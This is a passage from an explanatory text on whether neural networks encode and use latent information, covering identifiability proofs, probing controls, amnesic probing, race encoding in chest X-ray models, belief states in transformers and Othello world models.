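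The last test used photographs with human annotations from ImageNet-X, which describe how images vary using factors such as "darker", "brighter" and "texture". Reizinger and colleagues trained linear probes to predict these factors from two classifiers trained on the full ImageNet dataset, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 dimensions in the probed layer and a vision transformer with 768. They balanced the samples so that guessing would be right 50% of the time, and repeated the test on ten subsamples. The probes predicted most factors significantly better than chance, and did slightly better with the ResNet-50. Some factors, including "darker" and "brighter", could also be predicted from the pixels or from untrained networks. The researchers acknowledge that the factors are probably not the true latent variables, so the test offers only loose support for the theorem.

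### Too few dimensions

If the hidden layer has fewer than $n'$ dimensions, a linear representation has to map a whole line of latent vectors to zero. The network's predictions are then the same along that line even though the true probabilities differ. A nonlinear representation can adjust individual points to reduce this error. Zhou and Klindt prove that, outside special cases, the best representation is nonlinear, so the latent variables are no longer identifiable up to a linear map.

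In simulations with $n' = 8$ and 64 classes, a nonlinear encoder predicted better than a linear one when both had 2, 4 or 6 hidden dimensions. With 8 or 10, both came close to perfect predictions. Language models might have too few dimensions in this sense, because their vocabularies usually contain far more tokens than their last layer has dimensions. However, the theorem depends on the rank of $W^*$, which nobody knows for real text.

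### From mixtures to individual latent variables

Linear recovery can leave every neuron responding to a mixture of latent variables. Zhou and Klindt give two sets of further conditions that make it possible to recover each variable individually.

The first set requires exactly as many neurons as latent variables, and neither activations nor latent variables can be negative. Under the exponential distributions described above, the theorem concerns the minimum with the least total squared activation among minima of the loss that have the same variation within classes. At that minimum, each neuron represents one latent variable. The matrix $A$ can't contain negative entries, since these would make some activations negative. If a neuron mixes two latent variables, their product therefore adds a positive term to the total squared activation, so the total is lower when each neuron represents only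 one.

Ordinary training doesn't reliably find this minimum. Zhou and Klindt trained networks with five latent variables and five neurons, and scored how well individual neurons matched individual latent variables. Without weight decay, only 3 of 10 runs reached a score of 0.90 within a million updates, compared with all 10 at a weight decay of 0.03. Linear recovery was almost perfect in both cases, so weight decay mainly influenced which linear mixture the network learned.

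The second set of conditions allows more latent variables than dimensions, as long as only a few are active at once. For example, suppose a two-dimensional layer represents three latent variables by the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. If at most one of them is active, the activation $(2,2)$ can only mean that the third has the value 2. If two could be active, the same activation might also mean that the first two both have the value 2.

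More generally, suppose that at most $k$ latent variables are nonzero at a time, and that $A$ does not map any nonzero vector with at most $2k$ nonzero entries to zero. Then two different latent vectors never produce the same $Az$, because their difference has at most $2k$ nonzero entries. One can therefore recover $z$ by finding the sparsest vector that fits. Zhou and Klindt propose that this is why sparse autoencoders work.

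In a test with 16 latent variables compressed into 8 dimensions, a supervised sparse decoder recovered the variables almost perfectly, while ordinary linear regression explained only about half of their variance. Dictionary learning, which has to discover the directions on its own as a sparse autoencoder does, reached a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, but did notably worse when two or three were active. So an unsupervised method may not find the right directions even when the variables are recoverable in principle.

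Sparsity also doesn't help recover a latent variable that has no effect on the labels. In the three-class example, $W^*$ maps $(0,0,1)$ to zero, which violates the condition even for $k = 1$.

### Why gradient descent can preserve what the labels don't require

These theorems explain how networks recover causes that affect their labels, but not why a network trained on merged labels still distinguished airplanes from dogs. A network can minimize the loss with or without that distinction, so the explanation has to involve how training reaches its solution.

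Gradient descent has its own inductive bias, which is easiest to see in a linear model. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and a target of 2. Any pair of weights that adds up to 2 fits. The gradient changes both weights by the same amount, so training from $(0,0)$ ends at $(1,1)$, and training from $(1,-1)$ ends at $(2,0)$. In each case gradient descent finds the solution closest to its starting point. When it starts from zero, the model relies equally on two redundant inputs, although it could have ignored one. Hermann and Lampinen's experiments show that deep networks don't follow such a simple rule, because the networks relied more on features that were easy to read.

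A similar argument applies to the invisible part of a representation. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to $h$ is $U^\top(q-p)$, a combination of the rows of $U$, so it has no component along directions that $U$ maps to zero. In the three-class example, suppose $U$ is fixed and the network learns a linear map $h = Az$. The loss never updates the third row of $A$. If that row starts as a random mixture of $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, it stays that way, so $z_3$ remains in the representation. Weight decay would gradually shrink the row toward zero. If each step multiplied it by 0.9999, less than 1% of it would remain after 50,000 steps.

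In real networks, the same weights in earlier layers affect both the parts of the representation that the readout uses and the parts it doesn't. Fitting the labels can therefore change distinctions that the readout doesn't use. Yang and colleagues analysed a small nonlinear network in which this happens.

The data come from four clusters. The cluster means are at right angles to each other and have the same length $\tau$, and each example is its cluster's mean plus Gaussian noise. Clusters 1 and 2 share the label +1, and clusters 3 and 4 share the label −1. The network has one hidden layer, and its output is the sum of the hidden activations. Training updates only the first layer's weights, which start from small random values. For small inputs, the activation function is $\sigma(a) = a^3/3$. Under the theorem's conditions, after a set number of training steps, the representations of two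 examples from cluster 1 are very probably much more similar than those of one example from cluster 1 and one from cluster 2.

The proof follows how each neuron responds to each cluster mean. Let $a$ be the product of a neuron's weights with the mean of cluster 1. Because the means are at right angles, examples from the other clusters hardly affect $a$. Ignoring noise, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes it by

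$$\Delta a \approx \tfrac{1}{8}\,\eta\tau^2a^2$$

The same rule applies separately to cluster 2. Since the change grows with the square of $a$, small initial differences become larger. If a neuron starts with a response of 0.02 to cluster 1 and 0.01 to cluster 2, the second response has reached only about 0.017 by the time the first reaches 0.1. The activation function cubes these values, which widens the gap further. A negative response shrinks towards zero. Since the starting weights are random, different neurons end up responding most strongly to different clusters, even when the clusters share a label. The neurons' responses to the noise in individual examples stay small compared with their responses to the cluster means.

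Sharing a label therefore doesn't pull two clusters together in this network. Training raises the output for both, but largely by strengthening different neurons. However, the theorem requires the noise to be small compared with the cluster means, so the clusters are already well separated in the input. It shows that gradient descent preserves this separation, but doesn't show that gradient descent can discover a separation hidden in the input.

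The setting is also far from ordinary training. The number of input dimensions must greatly exceed the cube of the number of examples, so 100 examples would require more than a million dimensions. The simplified loss, $-y\hat{y}/2$ for a label $y$ and an output $\hat{y}$, has no minimum because it keeps falling as correct outputs grow. Yang and colleagues note that it approximates the more usual logistic loss early in training, when outputs are small. The theorem doesn't cover the much later stage in which neural collapse occurs.

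## Does the network use what a probe can read?

The probe that recovered ten classes from a network trained on five labels showed that the network's activations contained this information, but not that its output depended on it. A network encodes a property if researchers can read it from a layer's activations, and uses the property if changing it there changes the output as expected. A network can encode a property without using it, so the two claims need different experiments.

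### Three sources of a probe's accuracy

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes a typical probing study. Researchers train a network on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. Then they record the network's activations on new sentences, train a probe to predict the main verb's tense from those activations, and test it on further sentences.

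If a probe accurately predicts a verb's tense from a network's activations, the network may have computed tense because doing so helped with its task. But tense may also have been easy to read from the input and remained so in later layers. Or the probe may have learned to work out tense itself. If the activations still reveal which verb form the sentence contains, a probe can memorise that "walked" is past and "walks" is present.

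Researchers can check for information that came through from the input by probing the input itself, or an untrained network of the same design. To find out how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave it a second task with meaningless labels. They probed ELMo, an early language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. In the real task, the probe had to assign each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. In the control task, every word in the vocabulary received a random tag and kept it. If "cat" draws tag 17, the right answer for "cat" is 17 in every sentence. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise the word and memorise its tag. Hewitt and Liang define

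$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Three of their probes show why this matters. All of them look equally good on the real task.

| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

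The large nonlinear probe can memorise almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage may come from making each word's identity easier to read.

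Selectivity has its own problems. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe reached 74.5% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions whether success on a control task is due to the probe alone, since some representations make words easier to memorise than others.

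An alternative is to measure how much effort the probe needs. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) counts the bits required to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, so a complicated or slowly learned rule takes more bits. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites one layer from that work where accuracy was only modestly higher on the real task (97.5%) than on the control (91.9%), but the real labels took 85 kilobits and the control labels took 470.

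Researchers now adapt control tasks to the shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would lead to a correct answer when inserted into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. The real probes still had a higher AUROC than the control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

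### Properties that cannot help

Even a selective probe can't show whether the network needed the property. To test this, Ravichander and colleagues built training sets in which the property never varied, so it carried no information about the right answer. From 392,702 sentence pairs for natural language inference, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. They made similar sets in which every subject or every object was singular. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which the property varied.

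They then probed all the networks on sentences where the property did vary. The probe's training and test sentences shared no relevant verbs or nouns, so it could not succeed by memorising words. The table gives probe accuracy for one of their designs, which reads a sentence in both directions and averages its activations. Chance is 50%.

| Word vectors at the start | Property in training | Tense (%) | Subject number (%) | Object number (%) |
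|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Varied | 82.9 | 79.5 | 76.1 |
| Pretrained | Constant | 82.8 | 78.8 | 75.5 |
| Random | Varied | 63.8 | 68.5 | 63.9 |
| Random | Constant | 63.1 | 69.1 | 63.8 |

The probe did almost equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. Starting from pretrained word vectors mattered far more. These vectors come from an earlier training run with a different objective, and they already contain much of what the probe found. Most of the tense information that a researcher might credit to the inference task therefore came from the vectors.

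The probes beat chance even with random word vectors. One reason may be that training does not push a network to discard a constant property, even though computing it does not help with the task. The control also did not keep tense quite constant, because the automatic labels used to select past-tense sentences agreed with the benchmark's labels only 89% of the time.

In a second experiment, Ravichander and colleagues made the irrelevant property vary. The premise and hypothesis were strings of a's and b's, and the hypothesis counted as following from the premise if both began with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random place after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The c was noise, but a probe could tell whether a string contained one considerably more often than chance. The probe could also do this when the c was linked to the first letter of the premise,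 and when it predicted the answer.

They repeated this with networks of 10 to 600 hidden units. All of them did about equally well at the main task, but the smaller ones encoded c less well. Apparently, training does little to remove unneeded information from a network with spare capacity. Making the probe larger didn't reliably raise its accuracy. The experiment shows that noise can survive training, but not that training made it easier to read. In Hermann and Lampinen's image networks, training made irrelevant features harder to read.

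### Removing a property

If a network uses a property, deleting it from the activations should damage the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words. They trained a linear probe to predict a property, removed the directions the probe relied on, and repeated both steps on what was left until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common value.

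For a probe with a single direction $w$, one round of removal replaces each activation vector $h$ with

$$h' = h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

For example, if $w = (1,1)$ and $h = (3,1)$, then $h' = (1,-1)$. The product $w \cdot h'$ is zero for every $h$, so this probe can no longer tell inputs apart.

Removing many directions does damage no matter what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word from its last layer. The words were not masked in this test, so BERT's accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

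| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
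| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing part of speech did much more harm than removing random directions. Removing phrase boundaries did no harm, although a probe could read them about 85% of the time. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the harm from removal, though six is a small sample.

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's layer leaves only 30, and removing random dimensions was nearly as harmful. A word's position in the sentence is also related to its grammatical role, so directions that predict the role may carry the position too, and the network may have used only the position. Elazar and colleagues tested for this by supplying the deleted property again as an extra input and retraining the final step. Accuracy returned to 92.7% with 45 part-of-speech tags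 but reached only 73.8% with grammatical relations, so removing the relations must have destroyed other information too.

Removal can also miss information that the network does use. The network might have used the phrase boundaries in an earlier layer, so that removing them from the last one has no effect. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Removing the same property can therefore have no effect in one task and a small effect in another. The method also deletes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers may extract the property nonlinearly.

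### Changing it instead

Many kinds of damage make a network worse, so a drop in accuracy is weak evidence that the network used a particular property. A better test is to change the property to a different value and compare the effect with a prediction. Suppose a layer encodes whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the network uses this information, changing the activations from singular to plural should make "are" more likely than "is" and leave predictions unrelated to number mostly unchanged. According to Truong, Ravfogel and colleagues require that such a test alter one factor, leave the rest as intact as possible, and check whether the effect goes in the predicted direction. Researchers have run tests of this kind on board positions in networks trained on Othello games.

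Researchers need to compare an intervention with equally large changes in other directions, because a large enough change will alter almost any output. An intervention can also mislead if the chosen direction encodes a second property correlated with the first. Finally, some edits create activations that no real input produces, and these may affect the output through a part of the network that plays no role on ordinary inputs.

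### Do X-ray models use a patient's race?

The difference between encoding information and using it matters in medicine. Networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, which expert radiologists apparently can't do. Gichoya and colleagues found that a probe could read race from networks trained only to detect disease, and warned that such networks might base diagnoses on race.

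In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined whether a network uses the racial information a probe can read. They used two American datasets, CheXpert (127,118 scans) and MIMIC-CXR (183,207 scans). They trained a DenseNet to detect 14 conditions, then froze it and trained a new final layer to predict race. On CheXpert, this probe distinguished Black patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.78. But the same method gave 0.79 on a network trained only on White patients' scans, 0.78 on one trained only to classify everyday photographs, and 0.67 on one with random weights. Training on disease labels therefore isn't needed to explain why race was readable.

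To look for signs that the network used race to detect disease, Glocker and colleagues examined the directions in which its representations varied most. The direction that best separated disease from no disease showed no obvious pattern by race, although statistical tests found one small difference, between Asian and Black patients. They also trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. It encoded race much more strongly, but its disease detection stayed about the same.

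Glocker and colleagues then checked whether differences in performance came from the composition of the test data. On CheXpert, the original network wrongly gave a "no finding" result to 23% of Black patients who had a finding, compared with 20% of White patients. When the researchers resampled the test set to balance race, age and rates of disease, both figures were 20%. In the resampled data, the network still detected only 72% of cases of pleural effusion (a build-up of fluid around the lungs) in Black patients, compared with 78% in White patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, although its scores for pleural effusion differed between Black patients and the other groups, and they acknowledge that their methods could miss a weak dependence.

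Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, concluded instead that their models use demographic attributes as shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, covering four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training algorithms and various settings. For each model, they measured how well a linear probe could read an attribute and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups. The difference tended to be larger in models where the attribute was easier to read, with correlations of 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, 0.82 for age and "no finding", and 0.59 for sex and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung).

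Both teams accept that a network can encode an attribute without using it, but they differ over whether the further evidence establishes use. Glocker and colleagues looked for a link between race and disease inside particular networks and found little. Yang, Zhang and colleagues infer use from a correlation across networks between how strongly they encode an attribute and how large the gap between groups is. The composition of the test data can't fully explain that correlation, since it was the same for every model in a comparison. But a training setting might strengthen the encoding of age and, separately, widen the gap between age groups. Some of the algorithms provide better evidence because they change the training on purpose. DANN, for example, trains the network against an adversary that tries to read the attribute, and it could close the gap with little loss of overall performance.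 But GroupDRO could too, and it gives more weight to groups with high error without directly targeting what the network encodes.

The results at other hospitals favour Yang, Zhang and colleagues' view that encoding matters. They tested the models on five outside datasets, in 42 combinations of dataset, task and attribute. Models that were fair on their home data were often unfair elsewhere. On average, choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information led to smaller fairness gaps at new sites than choosing the model with the smallest gap at home. A probe can therefore help researchers choose between models, even if it can't show what information any one of them uses.

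Later work suggests that a performance gap between groups is weaker evidence of a shortcut than it appeared. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) found no significant race difference in AUROC in any of 299 models at either of two hospitals. With a single decision threshold for everyone, though, false-positive rates differed significantly by race in 259 models at one hospital and 140 at the other. The differences were about as large when the image encoder had random weights. Such an encoder has learned nothing, but the classifier trained on top of it could still use racial information that passes through.

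Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, ran a removal test on 230,697 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, using six image models not previously trained on any of them. They subtracted the part of each representation that a patient attribute could predict linearly, trained a new disease classifier on the remainder, and measured the fall in AUROC.

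| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Fall in AUROC for disease after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the hardest of the three attributes for a probe to read, yet removing it reduced performance the most. Across 24 attributes, the strength of an attribute's statistical association with a finding explained about half of the variation in these drops. This would be expected if the classifiers relied mainly on clinically informative attributes. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together reduced AUROC by 0.026 but didn't narrow the performance gaps between sexes or age groups.

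Because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, it could make up for a missing attribute with correlated features. The small fall for race shows that the new classifier barely needed linear information about race, but the original classifier may still have used it. A nonlinear probe could also still read race from the altered representations, with an AUROC of 0.91. When the researchers repeated the test for five attributes with a nonlinear method of removal, race and sex again had the smallest effects, though not quite zero. All of these results come from one hospital's patients.

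A privacy study also shows that a pattern across models need not hold within one. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) ranked three X-ray encoders by how strongly they encoded demographics and by how much they leaked about patients, and the two rankings matched. But on CheXpert, how strongly each encoder encoded a patient's demographics had almost no relation to that patient's vulnerability to leakage. With only three encoders, the matching rankings could be a coincidence.

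### What each claim requires

Suppose a linear probe on the upper layers of the network that separates wolves from dogs can tell whether a photograph contains snow. Before researchers can say that the network encodes snow, the probe must do better than chance on new photographs, and a control must show that it hasn't simply memorised its labels. If a probe on an untrained network is just as accurate, the trained network still encodes snow, but the encoding can't be attributed to training.

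To show that the network uses snow, researchers have to change the activations. If it does, adding snow to the representation of a dog should push the output towards "wolf" more than equally large changes in other directions do, and removing snow should reduce accuracy most on photographs where snow is the best clue. If neither happens, the network may still use snow in an earlier layer or in a nonlinear form. Even if the readout ignores snow, a new readout could be trained to use it, since the probe can already detect it.

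Showing that the network learned to encode snow because of its objective requires comparing training runs. Researchers could train the same architecture, from the same starting weights, on photographs in which wolves and dogs appear in snow equally often. If snow becomes harder to read when it no longer predicts the label, the objective caused the difference. If snow stays just as easy to read, as tense did in the sentence networks, the input, the architecture or some earlier training explains why the network encodes it.

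## Do sequence predictors learn the process that produces their data?

Sequence predictors need no annotators because each token is the label for the tokens before it. A source that emits bits in groups of three can show what this kind of training rewards. The first two bits of each group are random. The third is their XOR, which is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ, so the source might produce 011 110 000 101.

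The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, so a network that had to predict only the second bit could ignore the first. But the first bit is needed to predict the third, because 00 must be followed by 0 and 10 by 1. A network that retains the first bit has an expected loss of ln 2 on each of the two random bits and zero on the third, or about 1.39 nats per group. Without the first bit, the network can only guess the third, which raises the total to about 2.08 nats.

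### Belief states

This calculation assumes the start of each group is known. If the input is a stretch from the middle of a long sequence, the network has to infer the group boundaries from the bits. For example, 001 can't be a complete group, because the XOR of 0 and 0 is 0.

An observer who knows how the source works, but can't see which stage it has reached, can assign a probability to each possible stage. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. The term comes from computational mechanics, a mathematical theory of what prediction requires, and it doesn't imply that a network has beliefs. The XOR source has five hidden states:

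| Hidden state of the source | Before any bit | After seeing 0 | After seeing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to start a group | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Has emitted a first bit of 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Has emitted a first bit of 1 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Must emit 0 as its third bit | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Must emit 1 as its third bit | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Each new token $x$ changes the belief state $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, according to Bayes' rule:

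$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. The denominator, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, is the total probability of $x$. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The last two columns of the table differ, but both predict 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the next bit is 0, the update leads to different predictions for the bit after it, which is 0 with probability 2/3 after 00 and 1/3 after 10.

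Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether trained networks represent such belief states. The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer of a transformer reads and adds to. They began with Mess3, a source with three hidden states and three possible tokens. Each belief state is a set of three probabilities, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal. After training a transformer on Mess3, they fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional final residual stream to the correct belief states, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

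The fractal emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone didn't cause it. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also reproduced the fractal on the rest. When the belief states were shuffled among the inputs, the fitted map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so regression doesn't produce the shape by itself.

The XOR source is the more interesting test because many of its 36 belief states share a next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues could not fit these states well from any single layer, but they could after joining the activations of all layers into one vector. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the corresponding belief states, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. They matched distances between next-token predictions much less well, with an $R^2$ of 0.31. Joining the layers gives the regression more inputs, which makes a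 good fit easier, but that wouldn't explain why the representations match the belief states so much better than the next-token predictions.

### What the summed loss rewards

Shai and colleagues describe these representations as going beyond next-token prediction. That is true of the prediction at a single position, but training minimises the loss summed over all positions. As they explain, a distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one, and a network that has discarded it will then predict badly. A deflationist can therefore count the distinction between 0 and 1 as part of what the objective requires.

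A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries everything forward in a single state, so it can provably reach the lowest possible loss only if that state contains all the information about the past that helps to predict any part of the future. A transformer's attention mechanism lets each position draw on the activations at earlier positions, so the transformer could store only the raw bits and compute their XOR when it needs the result. It could therefore make the right predictions at every position, which is all the loss requires, without having a belief state at every position.

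Predicting perfectly does not require a linear representation of belief states. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer whose weights the researcher Rick Goldstein chose by hand, and it solves the XOR task perfectly without one. The linear arrangement in trained transformers therefore results from inductive bias.

Prediction alone cannot identify the process that produced a set of sequences, because infinitely many hidden Markov models (sources with hidden states and fixed transition probabilities, like the two above) can generate exactly the same ones. Similarly, images alone could not identify the original disc of latent variables. Prediction can identify which pasts lead to different futures. Shai and colleagues therefore expect networks to represent belief states over the smallest model that generates the data, even if a different process produced it.

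Their sources had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. They expect that the full set of belief states for natural language or board games would need more dimensions than the residual stream has, so a network could represent it only in compressed form. They did not test whether their networks use the belief states they encode. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives an algorithm by which attention could carry out a restricted version of the belief update, and compares the algorithm's predictions with trained transformers. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers trained on the joint output of interacting agents. If the agents' hidden states start out uncorrelated, a network can store one belief state per agent instead of a probability for every combination of hidden states. For two agents with ten states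 each, this takes 20 numbers rather than 100. The trained transformers contained separate linear representations of the agents' belief states. The paper hypothesizes that these representations also influence the output.

### Othello

Shai and colleagues point out that in a board game, the position on the board determines which continuations are possible, so it serves as a belief state. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) had already looked for such positions inside a network. In *Emergent world representations*, they trained a transformer on transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs that they enclose. The transcripts list only the square of each move, without the rules or the colors of the discs, but the network, known as Othello-GPT, learned to predict legal moves almost without error.

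Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the colour of the disc on each square from the network's activations. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer worked well. The team then changed the activations until the nonlinear probe's output for a disc switched to the other colour. The network's predictions shifted to the moves that would be legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network was using the information the probe had decoded to predict moves.

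Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent linear representations in world models of self-supervised sequence models*, found that a linear probe could read the board if its targets were "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white". These labels suit the task because the same rule for legal moves then applies on every turn. They also explain why linear probes for black and white had failed. "Mine" means black on black's turn and white on white's turn, so a disc's colour is an XOR of "mine or yours" and whose turn it is, which no linear probe can compute from those two facts alone. Nanda and colleagues could also change the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations.

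The two studies give strong evidence that the network encodes the board and uses it to predict Othello moves, but they don't show that it computes the board the way a player would. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis of an Othello model, which found that the model's internal computations resembled a "bag of heuristics" more than a coherent model of the game.

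### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network relies on the board, or on any other proposed world model, when it learns something new. They define a world model as a set of states and a function $\phi$ that assigns each input to a state. In their simplest example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and the tokens L, R and ⊥ mean a step left, a step right and no step. The sequences RRL and ⊥R both lead to position 2, so $\phi(\text{RRL}) = \phi(\bot\text{R}) = 2$.

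To test a pretrained network, they give each state a random output, 0 or 1. They label 100 inputs with the outputs of their states, fine-tune a copy of the network on them (continue its training on the new data), and record its predictions on other inputs. They repeat this with 100 different random labellings. The test measures which inputs the network treats alike rather than its accuracy, because the labels usually don't determine the right answer for a new input.

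If $\hat m_D$ is the network after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $1(a,b)$ equals 1 when $a=b$ and 0 otherwise, the inductive bias towards respecting state is

$$\text{R-IB} = \mathbb{E}_{X_i,X_j,D}\left[\,1\big(\hat m_D(X_i),\hat m_D(X_j)\big)\;\middle|\;\phi(X_i)=\phi(X_j)\right]$$

and the inductive bias towards distinguishing state is

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\mathbb{E}_{X_i,X_j,D}\left[\,1\big(\hat m_D(X_i),\hat m_D(X_j)\big)\;\middle|\;\phi(X_i)\neq\phi(X_j)\right]$$

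R-IB is high if sequences that end in the same place, such as RRL and ⊥R, get the same prediction after almost every fine-tuning run. D-IB is high if sequences that end in different places don't consistently get the same prediction. Both scores are needed because a network that always outputs 0 has a perfect R-IB and a D-IB of zero. With random labels, even a network that tracked every state correctly would give two different states the same output half the time, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

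They pretrained five kinds of network on next-token prediction for either the walker or Othello. The most probable next move was always legal for the walker and was legal at least 99% of the time for Othello. The table gives each score without and with pretraining.

| Network | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.80 | 0.23 / 0.63 | 0.99 / 0.80 |
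| LSTM | 0.46 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.92 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.68 / 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 / 0.48 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.68 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 / 0.62 | 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.47 / 0.65 | 0.90 / 0.69 |

For the walker, pretraining made every network's predictions follow the state more closely, though none came close to perfect. Scores were higher when the line had fewer positions. For Othello, pretraining raised R-IB in four of the five networks but left the transformer's unchanged, and it lowered D-IB in all five. An untrained network can get a high D-IB by making erratic predictions, so the drop isn't necessarily a change for the worse. But it does mean the pretrained networks often gave different boards the same output.

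Vafa and colleagues then asked which boards the networks confused. Two different Othello boards can allow the same next moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often produced a wrong board that still allowed the right set of next moves.

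This result may be compatible with the XOR experiment, even though the transformer there kept distinctions that the next token didn't need. Shai and colleagues found that those distinctions were spread over several layers and poorly represented in the last one. A short fine-tuning run might rely mainly on information that is easily accessible near the output, where boards with the same legal moves could have similar representations even if earlier layers separate them. Neither team tested this explanation.

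Pretraining was also more useful than the two scores suggest. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the networks to report simple facts about the board, such as whether it held more black or white discs. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on that question from 75.4% to 95.6%, and it helped every network on all three facts tested. Networks with better inductive bias scores tended to benefit more, although five networks are too few to establish a precise relationship. The scores also depend on the amount of fine-tuning. With 500 examples instead of 100, the pretrained transformer's D-IB on Othello rose from 0.62 to 0.85, while its R-IB fell from 0.70 to 0.58. The experiment therefore shows that these networks don't consistently extrapolate according to the board, but they may still have learned something about it from pretraining.

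### Orbits and nonsensical forces

In their best-known experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network trained to predict planetary orbits learns Newton's mechanics. Kepler could predict orbits from geometric regularities, such as each planet moving in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton later derived those regularities from forces, and his laws also apply to problems unrelated to orbits.

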